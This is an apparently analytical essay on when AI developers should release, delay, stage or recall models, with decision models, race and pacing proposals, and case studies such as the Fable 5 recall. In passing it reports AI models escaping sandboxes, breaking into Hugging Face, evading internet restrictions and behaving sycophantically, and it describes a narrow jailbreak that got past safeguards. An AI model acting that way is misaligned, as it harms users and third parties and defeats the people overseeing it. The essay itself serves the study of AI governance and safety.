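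By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It accepted that these requirements slow its releases. Seven weeks is a short time to close a gap that the company had attributed to the nature of the technology, so its safety cases are probably closer to a first attempt than to what a nuclear regulator would expect.

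Later that month the company proposed a similar burden for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for deliberate limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. By the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one serious violation in 1,000, a developer would have to stage about 3,000 realistic violations and catch every one.

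## Whether to go now or wait

Staging 3,000 realistic violations takes time, and meanwhile customers wait and rivals keep working. When a developer should stop collecting evidence depends on how much harm another test is likely to prevent and how much would be lost by the delay. A burden of proof doesn't settle this, because it only determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### What one more test is worth

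Suppose a developer can launch a system now, or run one more test and launch only if the system passes. The system is defective with probability *p*. Launching a defective system does harm *L*, and launching a sound one brings benefit *B*. The delay from testing causes a loss of *D*. The test catches a defect with probability *d* and wrongly stops a sound system with probability *f*.

Launching now has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. Testing first has an expected value of (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *D*. Subtracting the one from the other shows that the test is worth running when

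*p*·*d*·*L* > *D* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

Whether to wait for a test depends on how the harm it can be expected to prevent compares with the losses from the delay plus the benefit lost if a sound system fails the test and is stopped.

Suppose an AI system has a 2 per cent chance of a defect that would cause 1,000 units of harm if released, and would bring 100 units of benefit if sound. A further test would catch the defect half the time and wrongly block a sound system 5 per cent of the time, and the delay would lose 3 units of benefit. The test prevents 10 units of expected harm (0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000) and loses 7.9 units of expected benefit (0.98 × 0.05 × 100, plus 3 for the delay), so the developer should wait, though the margin is small.

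| What changes | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7.9 | Wait |
| A rushed test catches only 20% of defects | 4 | 7.9 | Go |
| The developer counts only a tenth of the harm | 1 | 7.9 | Go |
| The chance of a defect is 1%, not 2% | 5 | 7.95 | Go |
| A false alarm costs 10, not 100 | 10 | 3.49 | Wait |

The rushed test is far from worth waiting for. Even if it took no time, the loss from false alarms (4.9) would exceed the harm prevented (4), so the developer would do better to ignore it. The proper test was worth waiting for, so the decision that matters is the executive's decision to shorten it. Once the testing time has been cut, the executive can correctly argue that the remaining test isn't worth the wait.

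In the third case the test is as good as before, but most of the harm falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will launch, although everyone together would be better off if it waited. If the developer receives all of the benefit and bears all of the losses from delay, it would have to bear about 79 per cent of the harm before it favoured the test. If it had a tenth of the benefit, the harm and the losses from delay, it would make the same choice as everyone together, so the problem is that it keeps a larger share of the gains than of the losses. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a related result for a gamble that could kill everyone. In that model, a risk of a few per cent might be rational for humanity, but selfish actors should be willing to accept even more, although they would die too.

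Two honest people can also reach opposite decisions because one thinks the chance of a defect is 1 per cent and the other thinks it is 2, since the limit in this example is about 1.6 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a defect in a new AI system that precisely, so the decision model is better for finding out what people disagree about than for making the decision.

The model also assumes that a sound system that fails the test is lost for good, whereas engineers would usually investigate and launch later. If the loss from a false alarm is 10 rather than 100, even the rushed test is worth running, because its expected benefit is 4 and its expected loss is 3.49. The model further assumes that the developer will act on the result. If the developer would launch whatever the test found, the test adds a loss of 3 and prevents nothing. Finally, *L* is an average, so it may obscure a very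 small chance of an enormous disaster.

### Keeping the choice open

In the model, the developer decides only once whether to launch. In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, a choice that people can put off. People can't undo the development, but if they wait, they can still develop the area later. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more, a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify developing now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The extra value of waiting is usually called *option value*, though Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value.

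In the example above, launching now has an expected value of 98 − 20 = 78. If the developer will learn within a few months whether the system is defective, it can wait and launch only a sound system, which has an expected value of 98 minus the cost of the delay. The option to wait is therefore worth 20 before the cost of the delay, and a developer that launches now because 78 is more than zero gives it up.

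The option to wait is worth much less if the developer can withdraw the system after launch. If it could withdraw a defective system after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, launching now would be worth 98 − 2 = 96, and waiting for the same information would gain only 2. A developer about to publish a model's weights should therefore demand much better evidence than one that will host the model itself.

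The option value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. A developer that postpones a launch by three months but runs no new tests loses that time and gains very little. Waiting can also do irreversible harm to people who need the system, such as a patient who dies before a better treatment arrives.

### Learning from real use

If the reason to wait is to learn more about a system, a developer can reply that releasing it is the quickest way to learn. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. The argument assumes that real use reveals failures that laboratory tests miss, that the early failures will be small enough to repair, and that the developer will learn from them in time to protect users of the next model.

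There is good evidence that real use reveals failures that testing misses. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed its tests in April 2025, and users exposed the problem within days. But laboratories can find many failures without users. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that rate, 200 independent runs would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. The argument for learning from real use therefore applies only to failures that are rare or that depend on what real users do.

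In an October 2026 Atlantic essay, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, disputed the assumption that failures will stay small. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over".

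In The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had done both in the weeks before. But a company that pauses after an incident is still learning by trial and error, and Robinson argues that the incident may be too large to learn from.

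They disagree about whether the lessons from failures reduce the chance of another faster than the potential harm grows. Suppose a serious failure of each new model does ten times as much harm as a failure of the last one, and the lessons from each failure halve the chance of another. The expected harm still grows fivefold with each model. To keep it level, the developer would have to cut the chance of failure to a tenth each time. Nobody has measured either rate for AI, but the calculation shows why a method that worked well for GPT-2 might not work for a model that can break into other companies.

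Robinson's examples are good evidence that OpenAI's controls were weak, but weaker evidence against learning from customers. He pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face and to a model that got past restrictions on its internet access. Both happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, so holding back a release would not have prevented either one.

He wants AI companies to hire safety experts from industries that already manage high risks, such as nuclear power and aviation, and to develop a science of how models behave when nobody is watching. Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, as a defender of iterative deployment could point out, but a crash kills the people on one aircraft and some of those below, and investigators can ground the others of its type. Trial and error is reasonable as long as each error is limited in this way. For a model that meets this condition,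 a small first release will usually reveal most of what a large one would.

### The cost of delay

Another argument for going now is that delay withholds benefits. This is often decisive in medicine, as it was for the polio vaccine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of the argument for AI. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

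His simplest model is a go/no-go decision. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The model's setup makes that figure much less alarming. It compares launching immediately with never launching, and it assumes an enormous gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of one in three.

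A developer can usually launch later, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. As a rough example, a person with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the next year and missing the launch. If launching now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by 2.5 per cent of 80 per cent, or 2 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, but not if it would cut it only to 19.

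In Bostrom's fuller version, the best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. It is also short if research is very slow, because waiting gains little. The longest delays come when the speed of research is in between, and are typically a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and research is slow. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future, or who value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth.

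Bostrom then allows for faster research once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly rather than guess from weaker ones. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair for the development stage, where Bostrom often favours speed, but in his models it is usually best to hold at the final go/no-go decision.

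They also recommend testing during the hold. In one version, the decision-maker doesn't know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five figures in between. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that the risk is low. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a launch date fixed in advance doesn't allow.

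The most serious objection is that Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. If future generations count as well, the loss from human extinction is far greater than 40 years for each living person, while a few years' delay harms future generations very little. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that even very long delays can be best from that point of view if they make extinction less likely. A second objection is that the formula treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, although most people who would consider the first would reject the second.

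Bostrom anticipates much of this. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date. In a discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says that he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered. The paper therefore shows that delay has a downside people should take into account, but it gives little support for any particular date.

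Delaying an ordinary release also withholds much less benefit, because customers already have the previous model. If the benefit in the example where *B* is 100 builds up evenly over a year before a successor replaces the model, losing 3 units corresponds to a delay of about 11 days. The test prevents 10 units of harm, but false alarms offset 4.9 of them, so it is worth waiting for if it takes no more than about 18 days. An executive who says that delay withholds benefits should be able to do this calculation for the model in question, using its improvement over the old model rather than everything that AI might one day achieve.

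### The rival who will release anyway

A developer may accept that waiting would be better for everyone but still argue for going now because a rival will release a similar system anyway. This argument assumes that the rival has such a system, that the rival will release it whatever the developer does, and that a second release adds little harm.

People who make this argument can point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3.2 model with open weights in December 2025 and reported no safety tests in the accompanying system card, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell. Anyone can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Transformer worried that such releases strengthen the case for US companies to cut corners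 too, since the dangerous models will exist anyway.

V3.2 was slightly behind the best US models, and Transformer said it was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A US developer therefore could not use V3.2 to show that its own, stronger model's abilities were already available.

The argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway is fairly strong for some kinds of misuse and weak for accidents. A criminal who can already get one model to explain how to make a weapon gains little from a second. But when the danger is that a model will itself break into a company, each new model adds its own risk, even if a rival has already launched one carelessly.

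Even for misuse, the argument depends on the probability *r* that a rival would cause exactly the same harm if the developer held back. In the original example, the test then prevents only (1 − *r*) × 10 units of harm, so the developer should go if *r* is more than 21 per cent. This threshold is quite low, which helps explain why the argument is so persuasive. It is also why a developer should ask for evidence that the rival's model is ready and has the same ability.

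The rival can reason the same way about the developer. If both act on the argument, each makes the other's prediction come true, and both release systems they would rather have held back.

### Why careful developers can still end up reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster for everyone. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own.

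The leader in an AI race can be careful more easily when its lead is large and each team can tolerate the other winning. In a simple example, two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and giving up 0.1 of it gains 0.1 in speed. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the team behind has nothing to lose by giving up all its safety. The leader can then stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. Doubling the lead as well raises that to 0.8.

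The general finding is that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can increase it too, because a team that knows how far behind it is knows how much safety it would have to give up to catch up.

Unlike the teams in the model, real developers release many products and have no single finish line, and a failure may hurt the careless company more than its competitors. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra with rivals close behind it, which a strict version of the model would not predict. The model is still useful because it shows that wanting to avoid a disaster, as every team in it does, is not enough to slow a race.

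The *unilateralist's curse*, which Bostrom described with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, can arise even when developers aren't racing. If any one of them can release a system alone, the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. Suppose five developers can each release something that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody releases it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one does.

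If all five developers rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one wrongly releases the system will be closer to 10 per cent. If their mistakes were independent and they had to decide by majority, at least three would have to be wrong at once, and the chance would fall below 1 per cent. Even without a vote, a developer can learn from its rivals' decisions. If several competent rivals could have released a similar system but chose not to, that is some evidence that the system is more dangerous than it seems. People who argue that a rival will release first usually ignore this evidence and treat a competitor's restraint as an opportunity.

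### Proposals to slow everyone down

If developers hurry because each expects the others to go ahead, an agreement could remove that reason. Amodei proposed one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote it because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable models could take over much of the internet.

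Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, but not to stop training them. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

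Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks they could make better use of the extra time now. Bostrom likewise thinks a pause is most useful once the system exists. Amodei also feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

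In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the theory behind Anthropic's conduct, that a careful company at the front pulls the others towards better safety. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade if the leading company's safety is still far from adequate, and notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place.

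OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would commit to stay below a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He would base the limit partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Pachocki thinks that AI could start to produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might then fall behind.

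The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures from Pachocki's post. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. A single number that falls steadily as models improve would be much easier to put in an agreement than a long list of dangerous abilities.

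Pachocki listed the weaknesses himself. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't show which tasks a model can do, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without a change in its perplexity. A company could therefore obey the limit and still build a more dangerous system. He didn't say what the first limit should be, and press accounts don't mention any other developer that had agreed to one.

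He also published OpenAI's measurements, although he recognised that they would help competitors see where the company stands. In the race model, that kind of information makes things worse on average. But an agreement can't work without it, because nobody can check a limit on a quantity that companies keep secret. Publishing the figures is therefore a gamble that an agreement will follow. In a post quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman said the discussion could support the White House Accord, a legally non-binding agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

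### Would pacing help China or the leading companies?

The most common objection is that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would not, and China would take the lead. President Trump rejected slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also objected, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

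Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the US started with about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, to about 9.8 times. That is a good answer to the concern that tests and audits would lose the race, but pacing is meant to slow development by more than that.

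Amodei's aims are hard to reconcile. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels, but he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, the US could meet both aims only if its lead were longer than the delay. He would therefore combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft and copying of models, as The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they give China a reason to distrust the agreement that his last step requires.

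Chinese developers might slow down without any agreement. mtslive's *America First* suggests, while calling this speculation, that slowing US models might also slow open models elsewhere if those models depend partly on American progress. Companies could also keep developing models but delay their release, which Musk thought more likely than slower research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying release would protect the lead but do nothing about accidents inside the companies, which were one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

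Bostrom lists other ways a pause can go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may jump when it ends. These are good reasons to be careful about the timing and terms of a pause, but they are weaker objections to a limit that developers can lift when they meet a stated condition.

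Critics also suspect the companies of protecting themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. He doesn't think the industry should police itself. The proposal may be sound even if the motive is self-interest, but that motive is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules.

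A rule's design can show who benefits from it. A limit on the speed of progress favors the leader because it keeps every company in its present place, while a ceiling on capability lets slower companies catch up. By this measure, Pachocki's ceiling is less self-serving than a speed limit would be. But he has not said where the ceiling should be, and OpenAI would lose nothing for now if the industry set it well above OpenAI's best model.

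## Limited release, internal use and recall

Besides launching a model or holding it back, a developer can release it to a few users first, limit it to its own staff, or launch it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. How much risk each option removes depends on what the developer could still undo.

### What a developer can take back

A decision is *reversible* if the developer can withdraw the system, someone can undo its effects, and someone would notice a problem in time to do either.

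Withdrawing a hosted model is easy because it runs on machines the developer controls. OpenAI needed about a day to replace its sycophantic version of GPT-4o with the previous one. But it could not undo any impulsive decisions users had made with the model's encouragement.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later and loses most of its chance of noticing misuse, because the copies run on computers it has no access to. It can publish a corrected version, but a person who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install it.

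An *agent*, a model that acts in other computer systems rather than only answering questions, is harder to judge. The developer can stop a hosted agent as quickly as any other hosted model, but stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done. The owner of a system can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back a customer list that strangers have seen online because the agent posted it. An agent may also take hundreds of actions before anyone checks its records. Limits on what an agent can access therefore protect people better than the ability to switch it off.

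Developers can easily overestimate how soon they would notice a problem. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with *classifiers*, or filtering models, to block help with biological weapons, and these were among its most important safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to want a weapon, so the gap may have done no harm. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic took most of a year to notice it.

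### Releasing a model in stages

Developers use staged release to find problems while those problems can still hurt only a few people. They start with users they can identify and trust. They block the most dangerous functions or reserve them for a smaller group, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers then monitor what happens and widen access once certain conditions hold.

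Anthropic followed roughly this procedure with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because such a discovery could help attackers break in as well as help defenders make repairs, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first.

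| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Anthropic's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff across Anthropic | The model had to pass a 24-hour alignment review |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase | They could use it only for defensive security |
| 2 June | About 150 more, most of them providers of critical infrastructure | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
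| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals, who also got newer models | They had to apply for one of three levels of access |

The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos is the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. He says OpenAI acted on a general worry about GPT-2, whereas Anthropic was worried about a specific danger.

Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement, as its safety framework did not require it to. In the model's system card, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk as low in all four categories it assessed, none of which was cyberattacks.

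The first stage helped defenders. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the conditions for widening access were vague. Anthropic explained what new partners had to do to join but did not name any result from the first fifty partners that would have made it stop.

Anthropic's standard for general release is also hard to follow. In April, it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, but outsiders could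 not tell what had changed in that week.

### What a stage has to measure

A limited release is a test only if it could reveal a reason to go no further. Otherwise it is just a slower launch.

Anthropic's partners were defenders, so their experience was good evidence that the model helps defenders but very little evidence of what attackers would do with it. Suppose that one user in 100,000 wants to carry out a cyberattack, and that 200 organisations each let 100 people use a model. Even without vetting, the expected number of attackers among those 20,000 people is 0.2, and there is an 82 per cent chance that there are none. The limited release would therefore probably pass without an attack whether or not the safeguards work. To learn about misuse, the developer has to hire people to attempt it and count how often they succeed.

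The developer also has to know what share of failures it would notice. Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day and fails badly in one of every 100,000, or ten times a day. If users report 2 per cent of failures, the first report will come after 50 failures on average. If the developer then takes two days to withdraw the model, another 20 will occur, for a total of 70.

Even if the developer cuts use of the model by nine tenths, there will still be 50 failures by the first report, over 50 days instead of five, and two more during the withdrawal. If the developer also monitors the model well enough to notice half of the failures, the total falls from 52 to four.

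Poor monitoring is even more dangerous when a stage ends on a fixed date. If a model fails once a day and each failure has a 2 per cent chance of being reported, a 30-day stage has a 55 per cent chance of passing without a report. The developer would then widen access to a faulty model and treat the lack of reports as a good sign. It can guard against this by arranging test failures during the trial and checking how many its monitoring catches.

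The measurements a stage needs also depend on its purpose. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that the slow part was now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The number of flaws repaired would therefore be a better measure of the head start than the number found, because an attacker can still use a flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed.

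### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. By Friday night Anthropic was withdrawing both.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic assumed that people would find narrower jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually, so it tried to make jailbreaks hard to develop and to catch the people who used them. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help catch attackers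 and to find out afterwards what they had obtained.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrow jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

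The Trump administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak and misuse the models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

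Anthropic's main objection was that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough for a recall. If the government applied that standard across the industry, the company wrote, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument depends on two premises: that people can find a narrow jailbreak for every model, and that the government recalled Fable 5 simply because someone found one. The first is plausible, and the government did not publicly dispute it.

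The second premise is weaker, because the government never published its standard. The standard may have been that a jailbreak justifies a recall only when the model itself is exceptionally dangerous. That would have exempted less dangerous models, but each new model that reached the same level could still have been recalled. Anthropic's objection would therefore apply to the releases its rivals cared about most.

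Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could check its claim. If the result is right, the jailbreak itself did very little harm. An official could still have worried that a safeguard that failed within three days would fail again on something more serious. That worry would have been a stronger reason to examine the safeguards closely than to switch the model off before anyone had done so.

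The directive was also poorly suited to this worry. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive covered foreigners, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, hackers in the United States would have kept access to Fable 5 while legitimate foreign users, such as French hospitals, lost it.

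Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence. Bove writes that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to a weaker model. Tom's Hardware confirms that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls came off. Anthropic said that the center's researchers found both the old and the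 new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the public had to lose access to the model while Anthropic improved them. The government evidently did not require perfect protection, since it accepted a classifier that lets some cases through.

The recall shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from customers worldwide within hours. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but the recall disrupted anyone who had begun to rely on Fable 5. A company that has had to apologise for such a disruption may hesitate to recall a model when the evidence is just as uncertain and no official is forcing it to act.

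Anthropic has since proposed a scale to make such decisions less arbitrary. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, all of which have models or services to sell, so governments would have good reason to check the scores themselves.

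### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This supports the narrower reading of the Fable 5 recall, that officials were worried about one class of model rather than jailbreaks in general.

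OpenAI began a limited preview with 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told staff that the government was approving them customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Earlier in June, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also described its limits as voluntary, and Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration since before the recall. Still, it is hard to refuse a request from a government that has just forced a rival's best model off the market.

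In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default because it keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. OpenAI had also determined that the model did not reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model had found parts of attacks on two web browsers but had not put together a complete attack by itself.

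OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Twenty trusted partners can show quite well whether the safeguards obstruct honest work, because they will complain when the model refuses an ordinary request, but they can reveal little about whether the safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI therefore had outside experts keep attacking the safeguards during the preview, and it had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks.

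*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI, which set the public release for 9 July. The limits lasted 13 days and did less damage than the Fable 5 recall because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. A government that doubts a model's safeguards therefore does much less damage by raising its doubts before the launch than three days after it.

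### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that decides not to release a model may still use it every day. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it and said that it regularly trains exploratory models for internal use. Its decision was therefore to "proceed with limits" rather than "hold". Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what the models could do.

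Internal use removes some dangers. Criminals can't send requests to a model that only employees can reach, and the developer can read all the records and stop the model without disappointing customers. If the main worry is misuse by strangers, as it was with Mythos Preview, restricting a model to internal use is a real precaution.

Restricting a model to internal use helps much less if the worry is that the model itself will evade control, because staff can connect it to internal systems that no customer could reach. Staff also use the model when it is least reliable. Nearly all of the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic considered whether a model used heavily by a powerful organisation,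 for example to write critical code, might exploit its position. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

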